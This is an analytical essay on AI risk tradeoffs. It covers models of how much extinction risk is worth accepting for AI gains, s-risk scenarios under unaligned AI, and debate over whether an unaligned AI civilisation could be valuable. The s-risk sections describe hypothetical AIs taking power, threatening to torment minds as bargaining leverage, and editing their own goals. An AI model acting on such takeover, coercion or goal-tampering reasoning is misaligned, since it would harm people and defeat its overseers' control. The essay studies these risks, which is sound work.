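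As people get richer they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop using AI even at the lower risk. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Under logarithmic (log) utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Well-being can then grow without limit, and the value of a year of life rises slowly. Consumption must grow 55-fold to raise that value from six years' consumption to ten, where the expected gains and losses from using AI are equal. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at a risk of 1 per cent a year is e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 67 per cent, so a society with log utility should accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.

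The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. It is 1 for log utility. If it is 2, Jones's formula for a year's well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. An average American is now at 6, and no amount of money can take anyone above 7. The value of a year of life reaches ten years' consumption when people are only 57 per cent richer. In this case, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent.

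In Jones's other model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10 per cent or consumption becomes infinite at once. AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

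| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle row shows why longer lives matter so much, since the model caps well-being in any one year but not the number of years people can live. Infinite consumption raises an average American's yearly well-being only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually achieve most of that gain. With Jones's discounting, the future is worth 325 units per person without AI and 350 with infinite consumption, so a risk of more than about 7 per cent isn't worth taking. If people also live twice as long, the future is worth about 467 units, and the acceptable risk rises to 30 per cent.

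The ceiling also limits how far wealth could make up for lost power. With risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth adds only a sixth to an average American's yearly well-being. If losing all say over the future reduced well-being by more than that, no amount of money could compensate, although a longer life might. Poorer people would gain much more from wealth. But the formula is unreliable for very poor people, because it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. That conflicts with the survey evidence that most people, including many poor people, think their lives are worth living.

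Jones's model includes people born in the future as well as people alive today. When he puts more weight on the future and AI also halves the death rate, he finds that a risk of over 90 per cent can be worth taking, partly because the population keeps growing when fewer people die and the birth rate stays the same. He removes that effect in a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. With no discounting, a risk of up to 50 per cent is then acceptable.

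He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include it. A 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions where the original results did not show this.

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question about a takeover and get far more cautious answers. In their main case, growth after a takeover is 30 per cent a year and people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. A society with log utility should then accept a 45 per cent risk of immediate extinction, while one with risk aversion of 2 should accept a risk of about one in 100,000. They also consider a takeover that is certain to cause extinction later. This is worth having only if extinction is at least 42 years away with log utility, or at least 379 years away with risk aversion of 2.

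Jones's cut-off for infinite consumption, also with risk aversion of 2, is thousands of times higher. The gap comes mostly from how well off each model assumes people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption they need to survive. That already gives them 99.998 per cent of the highest possible well-being, so growth can add almost nothing. The average American in Jones's model has about 86 per cent. Jones's starting point is more believable, because he bases it on what people pay to avoid danger. The figure of one in 100,000 therefore deserves little weight, though both papers give good reason to think that wealth alone can't justify a large risk.

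### Launch now or wait?

If longer life is the main benefit, we can leave money out and count only years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) does this for people who already exist. Bostrom compares AI to heart surgery that may kill a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease.

In his simplest case, people have 40 years left without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching when

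(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. With a gain of only 20 years, to 60, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

These limits assume that every extra year is worth as much as the last. But few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Bostrom therefore also tries a formula from health economics in which additional years gradually lose value. For a simple choice between 40 years and 1,400, it lowers the limit only to about 93 per cent, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

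The more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance that a person dies that year and misses a launch that would have gone well. About 2.5 per cent of people die each year in the model. If launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, Bostrom's formula gives the following waiting times.

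| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If researchers make almost no progress, waiting only lets more people die of other causes, and if they progress very fast, they soon finish the safety work.

Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come once researchers have the finished system and can test it. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. But he warns that pauses can backfire, for instance by driving the work to less careful countries or by becoming a permanent ban. Effective anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence would also change the result, because people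 could then live long enough to wait for decades. Bostrom acknowledges this but doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is.

In the simple model, all the benefit comes from the 3 per cent chance that AI turns out well, so even a 97 per cent limit on acceptable risk doesn't imply that takeover is good for people. Bostrom adds that the acceptable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be as high as 100 per cent, since some people might survive it. That would require the survivors to have much longer or better lives, and an AI might have no reason to provide them.

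### The survival of the species

Some people think the human species should continue for its own sake, and most of Bostrom's case for speed doesn't apply to their view. Around 170,000 people die every day, and ageing kills anyone who waits long enough, but the species isn't dying out and could wait for centuries. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should accept a higher risk. *The standard case for delaying AI* reconstructs an argument that goes further, on which the shorter lives of people alive today matter negligibly compared with lowering the risk that the human species goes extinct or loses its power.

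Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Growiec and Prettner cite a possible evolutionary reason. When a tenth of a population dies, the survivors can replace those lost, but a lineage that keeps taking a one-in-ten risk of extinction will eventually die out.

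We can test the species view by changing Bostrom's gamble. Suppose that, instead of a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, an AI is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The expected number of years is the same, and Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of people who die. Most people would probably find this offer monstrous. Yet someone who cares only about the species should much prefer it to the original gamble, because 240 million people are certain to survive. So concern for the species can't explain why the offer is repugnant. A takeover that left a few thousand healthy people in a reserve would also satisfy the species view, even though it would be a catastrophe for nearly everyone alive.

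It is also hard to say why a species should matter apart from its members. Perhaps people value humanity as they value a language or a family line, in which case extinction would thwart something living people want. A critic in the discussion of Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that counting years of life leaves out such wishes, including "wanting the world not to end". The respondent accepts that people have these preferences and adds that concern for one's children favours a later launch, while concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. If wishes about the world's survival count among people's interests, even a person-affecting view should put the acceptable risk lower than Bostrom's simple model does. How much lower depends on how strong those wishes are, and someone who expects to die soon may hold them as strongly as anyone.

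### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Unlike the heart patient in Bostrom's analogy, most people cannot refuse the gamble on AI, and a surgeon may not operate on a whole town without consent because the average resident would live longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he sees the gamble as a threat to years he already expects to live.

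Even if the gamble would lengthen the average life, it might wrong people who didn't agree to it. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the leaders of AI companies, who may be the ones deciding, are probably less risk-averse than most people, given their past success in business, and that competition may push them to gamble even when they would rather not.

Defenders of the gamble can reply that not everyone consents to delay either. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for safer AI, but an 85-year-old with cancer would probably die first. Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for launching early. He doesn't claim that his calculations settle what governments should do.

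This reply shows that waiting harms people, but it doesn't make the two choices morally equivalent. A dying patient may take a dangerous experimental drug, but may not put it in the water supply, even if it would help most of the people who drank it. Most of us think imposing a deadly risk on others needs more justification than failing to rescue them. On a strictly utilitarian view, this distinction and consent matter only insofar as they affect the consequences.

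Consent also cannot require everyone to agree. Governments allow cars, aircraft and power stations, all of which kill some people who never agreed to the danger. People tolerate this because each person's risk is small, most people share the benefits, and they can vote to change the rules. A one-in-a-million risk from AI might be acceptable on similar terms, but a 10 per cent risk would be far larger than any that governments ordinarily impose, and if it went wrong, nobody would be left to change the rules.

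## Could a future under unaligned AI be worse than an empty universe?

A future under unaligned AI (M) would be worse than an empty universe (E) if the AI created many minds and enough of them lived in misery. Nothing we know rules this out. It is harder to say whether this is likely enough to put the expected value of M below that of E, and the answer depends heavily on how much weight we give to suffering.

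The argument that M is worse than E has four premises:

1. An AI that controls the future will create a vast number of minds.
2. Some of those minds will be able to suffer.
3. The AI will have no reason to prevent their suffering.
4. The suffering will outweigh whatever is good in that future.

A small share of miserable minds would be enough for an s-risk. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If one in a billion of them were miserable, each star would hold 10<sup>16</sup> miserable minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today. But the other minds might be happy, so concluding that such a future would be worse than nothing also requires the fourth premise, unless one thinks happiness can never make up for extreme suffering.

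On whether an AI's minds could suffer, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says only that some digital minds might be sentient. The amount of suffering would also depend on which kinds of minds can suffer. If very simple programs can, an AI will probably create huge numbers of sufferers by accident, but there may be few if suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular way of representing oneself.

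### Workers that feel pain

An AI that builds on a large scale will need helpers, both robots and programs without a body. Helpers that suffer as they work are called *suffering subroutines*. Pain makes an animal draw back from a fire and avoid the next one, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have produced pain because it is the simplest way to get this behaviour. An AI might build pain into its helpers for the same reason. Humans evolved empathy for reasons, such as the need to cooperate, that may not apply to an AI with no rivals, so it might never look for a design that causes less suffering.

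Such workers might also feel no happiness to offset their pain. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, whereas joy encourages play and exploration, through which animals gain skills and friends. An AI that gives its workers everything they need for their jobs may have little reason to make them capable of joy.

However, evolution is weak evidence of what an engineer would do. Evolution could only modify existing animals, while a superintelligence could design its workers from scratch. A worker needs some signal that things are going badly, but the signal needn't hurt. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving from lesser pleasures towards greater ones without ever suffering. Pain may also be a poor motivator for complicated work, because a person in agony can think of little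 else. But Bostrom has warned that anxious or unhappy minds might turn out to be the most productive. Nobody knows which kind of mind would be most efficient, and an indifferent AI would use that kind whether or not it suffered.

An unaligned AI might not need many sentient workers either. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would need flexible, intelligent robots to set up factories on unfamiliar planets, and if those robots learned to avoid danger much as animals do, they might feel something like stress and fear. Once the factories were running, simple machines could repeat the same steps, with no hunger, no predators and few accidents. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who thinks a superintelligence might do without consciousness because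 people need conscious attention mainly for new tasks. An experienced driver, for example, hardly uses it on a familiar road.

This reply is weaker if the AI's goal itself requires rich and varied computation, as human goals do. Even a paperclip-maker would need some scientists and a few supervisors on each planet, adding up to a great many minds across a galaxy. But if most of the AI's territory contained nothing that feels, that territory would be worth about as much as an empty universe. M would then be close to zero, and its sign would depend on the small part that had minds.

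### Simulated people and animals

An AI might also create suffering through its research. It could study human psychology by simulating people in enough detail for them to be conscious, placing them in various situations and then deleting them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". It could also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common intelligent aliens are, and a faithful simulation would include the starvation, disease and predation of the original.

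An AI would do less of this if it could find shortcuts. Tomasik thinks that ecosystems and brains may be too complex for simple models, in which case an AI could learn what they do only by running many detailed simulations. But he points out that simulating a planet exactly seems to take a computer bigger than the planet, so an AI with a billion planets could exactly simulate at most about a billion worlds. It would more likely use rough models and save the detail for what interested it, such as the cells of living things. Whether an animal in a rough model would feel anything is as uncertain as whether a simple program can.

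Even so, a billion replays of Earth's history would be an s-risk by definition, because they would contain a billion times as much suffering as the original. But they might use only a tiny part of the AI's resources, since it would need to learn most facts only once. Their effect on M would then depend on what the AI did with the rest.

### Conflict and threats

Workers and simulated animals would suffer as a side effect, but an AI might also cause suffering on purpose. According to Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk worries most about suffering that advanced AIs deliberately create during conflicts with one another.

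Suppose one AI cares about suffering and its neighbour doesn't. The indifferent AI could demand half of the other's stars and threaten to create trillions of tormented minds if it didn't get them. If the compassionate AI complied, nobody would be tormented, but it would have shown that such threats work. If it refused, the indifferent AI might carry out the threat so that others would believe its next threat.

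DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that rational AIs could fight even when both would do better to reach a deal, for the same known reasons that human states fight wars that leave every side worse off. For example, each side may be unsure what the other is willing to do, or they may have different ideas of a fair division. The guide adds that training could favour spite, since a tendency to harm others can sometimes bring an advantage, and that a system trained on human writing might imitate human vengefulness.

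Such disasters may be rarer than this suggests. If an AI were known never to give in to threats, nobody would gain by threatening it. AIs might be able to show each other their intentions more convincingly than governments can, and researchers are working on ways for them to bargain safely. Any estimate of how often bargaining would still fail is a guess.

Threats of torture only work on someone who cares about suffering, so two indifferent AIs would gain nothing by threatening each other this way. A galaxy with one compassionate AI and one ruthless AI may therefore be in more danger of deliberate cruelty than a galaxy ruled by a single indifferent AI.

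### Near misses

Getting an AI's goals almost right could be dangerous for a similar reason. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls such cases near misses and gives two simplified examples.

In one scenario, an AI contains a perfect formula, V, for how good an outcome is by human standards, and its makers tell it to maximise V. An error then reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −V and fills the galaxies with whatever people consider most terrible. Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, because error-correcting hardware and independent checks should catch such mistakes. But he notes that people sometimes cause the exact opposite of what they intend. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to call a hacker's email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped the hackers into the campaign chairman's account. If he had typed gibberish, no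 harm would have followed. DiGiovanni describes a similar mistake at OpenAI, where researchers wanted a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce as much of that text as it could.

In Tomasik's other example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The creatures have abnormal brains, and many suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer far less than with a reversed sign, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering. This failure is also more plausible, because it requires only a misunderstanding. Sotala and Gloor describe a related error, in which an AI learns human values but gives too much weight to the wrong ones. Some people in Victorian London, for example, opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the risk of improper dreams mattered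 more than the pain.

These cases show how partial success at alignment could make the worst outcomes more likely. A paperclip-maker would create minds only when they helped it make paperclips, whereas an AI that nearly shares human values would create as many as it could, because it would value them for their own sake. If it got them wrong, it would repeat the mistake everywhere.

Tomasik therefore expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as people do more alignment research. The risk would be roughly zero with no research, because AI goals would be nowhere near human values, and zero with perfect research. Whether further research is dangerous depends on whether we have passed the peak. Today's leading AIs learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their goals are probably already some way from a paperclip maximizer's, and giving up on alignment wouldn't change that.

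He also explains why the danger is greatest for people who want to *reduce* something rare. Suppose that, by default, the future will contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can remove at most that millionth. If there is a chance *p* that the concern gets reversed and the AI creates as much suffering as it can, the concern does more harm than good in expectation whenever

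*p* > 1/1,000,000.

The calculation comes out the other way for happiness, which is also rare. An AI with a reversed goal could destroy only the little happiness that would otherwise exist, while one with the correct goal could create an enormous amount. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the figure of one millionth is only a placeholder. He thinks concern for suffering is probably still worth spreading among people, who can think carefully about such traps, but he is less sure about building it into an AI.

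He also doesn't claim that near misses are worse overall than complete failures. An AI with roughly human values might avoid creating people or animals in the worst kinds of agony, whereas a paperclip-maker would run any simulation that was useful to it. A near-miss AI might also have such a distorted idea of sentience that it created very few sentient beings.

### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

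In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that developers choose designs that no small error could turn into something worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. An AI that contains V fails this test because a single flipped sign would turn V into −V, and because anyone who wanted to threaten the AI could use V to work out the worst possible threat.

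Yudkowsky explains why adding a decoy to the AI's goals would not solve this problem. The decoy would make the AI regard a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it as the worst thing in the universe. If the sign were reversed, the AI would cover the galaxies in paper, which is no worse than paperclips, and anyone who threatened it would threaten to print the string. But the AI would realise that nobody would ever print the string if the AI didn't mind, so the easiest way to prevent the printing would be to delete the decoy from its goals.

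He prefers to leave the dangerous information out of an early AI, which could carry out limited tasks and avoid large effects that its operators hadn't approved without a full account of human values. People labelling examples for it would mark both death and fates worse than death as "bad", so the AI would not learn to tell them apart. Reversing its goal would then not make it pursue torture. He thinks this precaution is practical because few outcomes are worse than death, and most simple goals would lead an AI to kill everyone instead.

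This advice may be hard to follow with current methods, because models are trained on human writing, which includes detailed accounts of what people find unbearable. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies a different part of the problem, which is how language models become spiteful, sadistic or punitive.

Sotala and Gloor suggest a fallback goal, a simple, modest aim that an AI would adopt if its main goal failed certain checks. They warn against choosing "reduce suffering" as the fallback, because other AIs could exploit this by threatening to create suffering. Proposals like these don't require a full solution to alignment. *Suffering focused AI safety* (Foundational Research Institute, 2016) argues that avoiding a set of bad outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific good outcome.

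### Are humans the greater danger?

Indifferent AIs would seldom want anyone to suffer, but humans sometimes do. Many people think wrongdoers deserve pain beyond what would reform or deter them, and a few enjoy inflicting it. Humans might also cause suffering through entertainment, for instance by filling enormous war games with characters who can feel pain. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks, since a cruel ruler could use an obedient AI to hurt people, and even well-meaning people might spread life across space without much concern for its welfare. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* similarly argues that aligning AI with today's values could make today's neglect of suffering permanent.

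Tomasik tried to compare the two dangers by scoring how much suffering might come from a "rogue" AI and from a "human-inspired" one, though he called his figures made up. Negative scores stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker minds and other subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
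| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Ways to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228 |

The difference between the two sums means nothing, given how the scores arose. The individual rows are more useful because they show why someone who cares mainly about suffering might be unsure which future to fear more. Empathy should make human-run workplaces and experiments gentler, but humans have more reason than unaligned AI to create conscious beings.

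If humans are the more likely source of extreme suffering, that counts against a future under human control (H) but doesn't make one under unaligned AI (M) any better. Both could be worse than an empty universe. The scores also leave out happiness, so a total utilitarian can't use them to tell whether either future would be better or worse than an empty universe.

### How much does suffering count?

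This invented example shows that the verdict on M depends on the weight given to suffering. It divides M into three possible futures and measures happiness and suffering in the same units, with E at zero.

| Future under unaligned AI | Probability | Happiness | Suffering | Value on the total view | Value if suffering counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeless machinery | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
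| Contented AI society with some miserable workers | 20% | 100 | 5 | +95 | +50 |
| Near miss or disastrous conflict | 1% | 0 | 500 | −500 | −5,000 |
| Expected value of M | | 20 | 6 | +14 | −40 |

On the total view, M is better than an empty universe, and a total utilitarian would accept the workers' misery if the happiness around them were impossible without it. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, M is much worse than an empty universe. Both verdicts are based on the same facts in the table. M is better than an empty universe as long as suffering counts for less than about 3.3 times as much as happiness.

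The verdict also depends on the probability of the worst future. If that probability rose at the expense of lifeless machinery, M would fall below zero on the total view at about 4 per cent, or at just 0.2 per cent if suffering counted tenfold. The probability of the contented society matters to the total view as well. If it fell from 20 to 5 per cent, expected suffering would slightly exceed expected happiness, and M would be slightly below zero even on the total view.

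We have no measurements that could settle these probabilities. Sotala and Gloor argued that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but they counted any future with vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, including futures that are good on balance. DiGiovanni considers only the worst s-risks, those that could outweigh a whole civilisation's happiness, and thinks they are much less likely than extinction because there is no direct evidence for them and most agents have goals other than causing pain. That reasoning seems right for deliberate torment on a cosmic scale, but it is less reassuring about misconfigured minds, which could arise without anyone wanting them.

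Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful argument, due to Carl Shulman. It assumes that the most intense pleasure takes no more energy to produce than the most intense pain. An advanced civilisation that spent even a small part of its resources on producing pleasure as efficiently as possible could then create enough to exceed all accidental suffering, so a slight preference for kindness might be enough to make the future good. The argument favours H more than M, because an indifferent AI has no such preference. It also applies in reverse to an AI that produces suffering efficiently as a threat.

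On the view that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, the contented society's happiness can't outweigh the agony of even one of its workers, so M can be better than E only by preventing suffering that would otherwise have happened. It might do so on Earth, where wild animals would go on starving and eating one another for millions of years if humans died out and no AI replaced them. A paperclip-maker would probably destroy the animals' habitats along with everything else. Someone who held this view and thought that the AI's machinery would feel nothing could therefore prefer a universe of paperclips to one in which humans had died out and no AI had replaced them.

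## Could a civilisation of unaligned AIs be good in itself?

A civilisation of unaligned AIs could be good in itself if its members, or beings they created, had lives worth living. It is harder to know whether it would be as good as a human civilisation. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that a total utilitarian has no strong reason to expect less value from unaligned AIs than from humans. His critics reply that some humans already want to fill the universe with good lives, and that nobody knows whether AIs would want that.

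### Barnett's argument

The case that Barnett makes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* has roughly this form:

1. Total utilitarianism counts everyone's welfare equally and gives no special weight to what humans want.
2. Unaligned AIs may well be conscious, so their lives could go well.
3. Unaligned AIs will learn largely from human writing, so they will share human moral concepts even if they don't share human preferences.
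4. Most humans aren't utilitarians, and some common moral views work against utilitarian aims.
5. So unaligned AIs may do about as much for total welfare as humans would, and alignment is roughly neutral on this view.

To illustrate the first two premises, Barnett compares a person who wants a luxury watch with an AI that wants to make a paperclip. Neither goal is worth much in itself, but if the person and the AI both enjoy achieving their goals, a utilitarian has the same reason to value each one's enjoyment. Even a civilisation devoted to making paperclips could therefore be full of contented minds.

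To support the fourth premise, Barnett points out that few people want to create as many happy beings as possible. People create billions of conscious animals, but mainly to eat them. Most people would rather leave wild habitats alone than use the land for data centres full of happy digital minds. Although birth rates are falling, he knows of no country that has proposed forcing people to have children or letting parents sell their children's labour. An AI that cared less about unspoiled nature might do more for total welfare than one that respected human wishes. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also doubt that human preferences are the right target for alignment, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

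Barnett thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance, and perhaps more than 40, that alignment work does harm on the total view. He still supports the work because it would help people alive today. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that he would be happy to give unaligned AIs legal rights and some control of the future, as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values.

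The third premise supports less than it seems to, because an AI can understand what people mean by cruelty without minding it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without valuing it. Barnett accepts this, but he thinks an AI trained on human writing is unlikely to have a goal as strange as maximising paperclips.

He also pictures unaligned AI as mild. He compares it to an employee who wants different things from the boss but is docile and fits into society, and he assumes that developers will keep training AIs to behave in human-like ways. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the argument with him, replied that this sounds as if alignment had largely succeeded. Shah's reply matters for a future under unaligned AI (M) because such docile AIs would be unlikely to take power. AIs that did take power would probably not be typical of unaligned AIs, so we should be less confident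 that they would resemble the people whose writing they learned from.

### Would the AIs be conscious?

Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor, a primitive flatworm, more than 530 million years ago, and their brains have almost no inherited structures in common. If both are conscious, as many people believe, consciousness has evolved more than once and probably isn't a rare accident. Barnett adds that most theories of consciousness describe it in terms of how a system handles information. On global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of the information it makes available at once to all its parts, such as memory, speech and planning. A computer might do that as well as a brain does.

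Shah thinks the octopus shows only that consciousness is common among *evolved* minds. An animal has to learn with the same brain it is using to act, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to help it do both at once. But when developers train a language model, a separate procedure measures the model's errors and adjusts its internal settings. The model doesn't receive that measurement as an input, so it has no obvious equivalent of feeling rewarded or punished. Shah gave about a 20 per cent chance that something like this explanation is right, and called the number "very made-up".

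In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published experiments testing global workspace theory against integrated information theory, the view that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people, and the results conflicted with important predictions of both theories. So it is uncertain which features make even a human brain conscious, and we can't simply look for the same features in an AI.

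Later that year Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether language models could notice changes to their own internal states. He inserted the pattern of activity that represents a particular concept into a model, then asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests a limited ability to monitor internal states, but a system could have that ability without feeling anything. An AI's claim to have feelings is also weak evidence that it has them, because the AI learned to talk about feelings from people who had them.

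Uncertainty about consciousness lowers the expected value of M, though perhaps not by much. If unaligned AIs are 70 per cent likely to be conscious, and their civilisation would otherwise be as good as a human one, it is worth 70 per cent as much in expectation. Barnett replies that AI minds might hold more welfare than human brains in the same amount of matter, since engineers could design them to be compact. If they held 50 per cent more, the gap would close (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). However, a human civilisation could build compact minds too, so this favours M only if the AIs are more likely to create them.

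Consciousness in AIs would also make it harder for a future under human control (H) to be good. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024) argues that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them aligned without mistreating them.

### Children or corporations?

The essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* was published in 2018 by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI. As *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains, it distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient from whether we would be glad to see its goals achieved. Christiano thinks an AI's goals matter far more for the long-term future than its experiences do. For example, an AI that loved its work could cover the galaxies in paperclips that no one else would enjoy.

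Some people think we should be glad for our AI successors whatever they choose to do, as parents are glad for children who live in their own way. Christiano replies that we could just as well compare AIs to corporations. Optimists imagine machines spreading through the universe and making strange new kinds of art, but an automated PepsiCo might spread instead, maximising something like profit. That might have some value, but this is far from obvious. Christiano thinks neither comparison is accurate enough to settle the question.

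The comparison with corporations still shows how a process that rewards results can produce an outcome that nobody involved would have chosen. Tobacco companies sell cigarettes even though the people who work there have ordinary consciences. Developers likewise keep the AIs that perform well, and these need not be the ones that care about anybody. Barnett replies that even an AI bent on maximising PepsiCo's profits could be conscious and enjoy its success. That gives us a reason to count its welfare, but hardly a reason to want it to control the galaxies.

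Christiano describes an admittedly implausible way of building an unaligned AI to show that one *could* be a good successor. People would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own, then show its members the real world and hand over control. These beings would be unaligned because nobody had designed them to want what humans want. But they might have friendships, art and moral debates, and they might well make worthwhile use of the stars.

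Christiano appeals to the golden rule. If we were in the simulation, we would want the people outside to let us out. They could also test whether the simulated civilisation would do the same for others, and hand over control only if it would. If many civilisations across the universe followed this policy, one that failed to align its own AI could still leave its world to decent successors, and might sometimes inherit another civilisation's world.

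One objection is that predicting how an alien society would behave could be as hard as aligning an AI. A civilisation inside a perfect simulation must also have less computing power than the people running it, so those people couldn't just watch what it would do in their position. Christiano replied that they could run the simulation many times under different conditions and ask the civilisation's members to help them understand it. But even if he is right, the AIs that companies are now building don't come from simulated evolution, so we can learn little about them from the thought experiment.

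Christiano still prefers aligned AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he describes a world in which humans hand over to AIs whose goals may differ from theirs. He thinks that, apart from extinction, mishandling this transition is the easiest way to send civilisation permanently in a bad direction.

### Drawing values at random

Shah finds it "pretty wild" to think that AIs with unknown values would serve total utilitarianism better than humans, because we know some humans are total utilitarians. He supports this with a simple model.

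Suppose that a million values are compatible with human moral concepts, and that humans hold 1,000 of them. One of the 1,000 is a value we care about, *v*, such as total utilitarianism. If humans give all their values equal weight, an AI aligned with them gives *v* a weight of 1/1,000. We can think of this as the share of the universe's resources that goes to *v*.

An unaligned AI instead draws some number of values, *S*, at random from the million. The chance that *v* is among them is *S*/1,000,000. If it is, its weight is 1/*S*. The expected weight of *v* is therefore

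(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000.

On average, *v* gets a thousandth of the weight under unaligned AI that it gets under aligned AI, however many values the AI has.

The factor of a thousand depends on the invented figure of a million possible values. If human moral concepts were compatible with only 2,000 values, *v* would get an expected weight of 1/2,000 under unaligned AI, half the weight humans give it. Barnett's third premise therefore matters, because the more that sharing moral concepts limits what a mind can care about, the less we lose when an AI draws its values again.

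The model also assumes that unaligned AIs get nothing from humans except concepts. Suppose instead that an AI inherits the full set of human values with probability *q*, and draws new ones otherwise. The expected weight of *v* is then

*q*/1,000 + (1 − *q*)/1,000,000.

Dividing this by the human weight of 1/1,000 gives

*q* + (1 − *q*)/1,000,

which is very close to *q* unless *q* is tiny. If *q* is 10 per cent, *v* gets about 10 per cent of the weight that humans would give it, and if *q* is 50 per cent, it gets about half. Even a modest chance of inheritance thus turns a thousandfold gap into a tenfold or twofold one. But M remains worse than H by the standards of *v* as long as *q* is below 1. Measurements of what current AIs prefer are relevant here, because they are evidence about *q*.

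Both versions leave out conflict between values. Suppose the human set contains the exact opposite of *v*, so that some people cancel out everything that others do for *v*. Human control then achieves nothing for *v* on balance, and drawing again is no worse. If the set contains two such opposites, drawing again is better. Barnett's fourth premise suggests that human values conflict in this way, but most of his examples show a milder conflict. Someone who protects a forest takes up land that could have held happy minds, but doesn't create misery to match the happiness elsewhere. Cruelty and the desire for retribution are closer to exact opposites.

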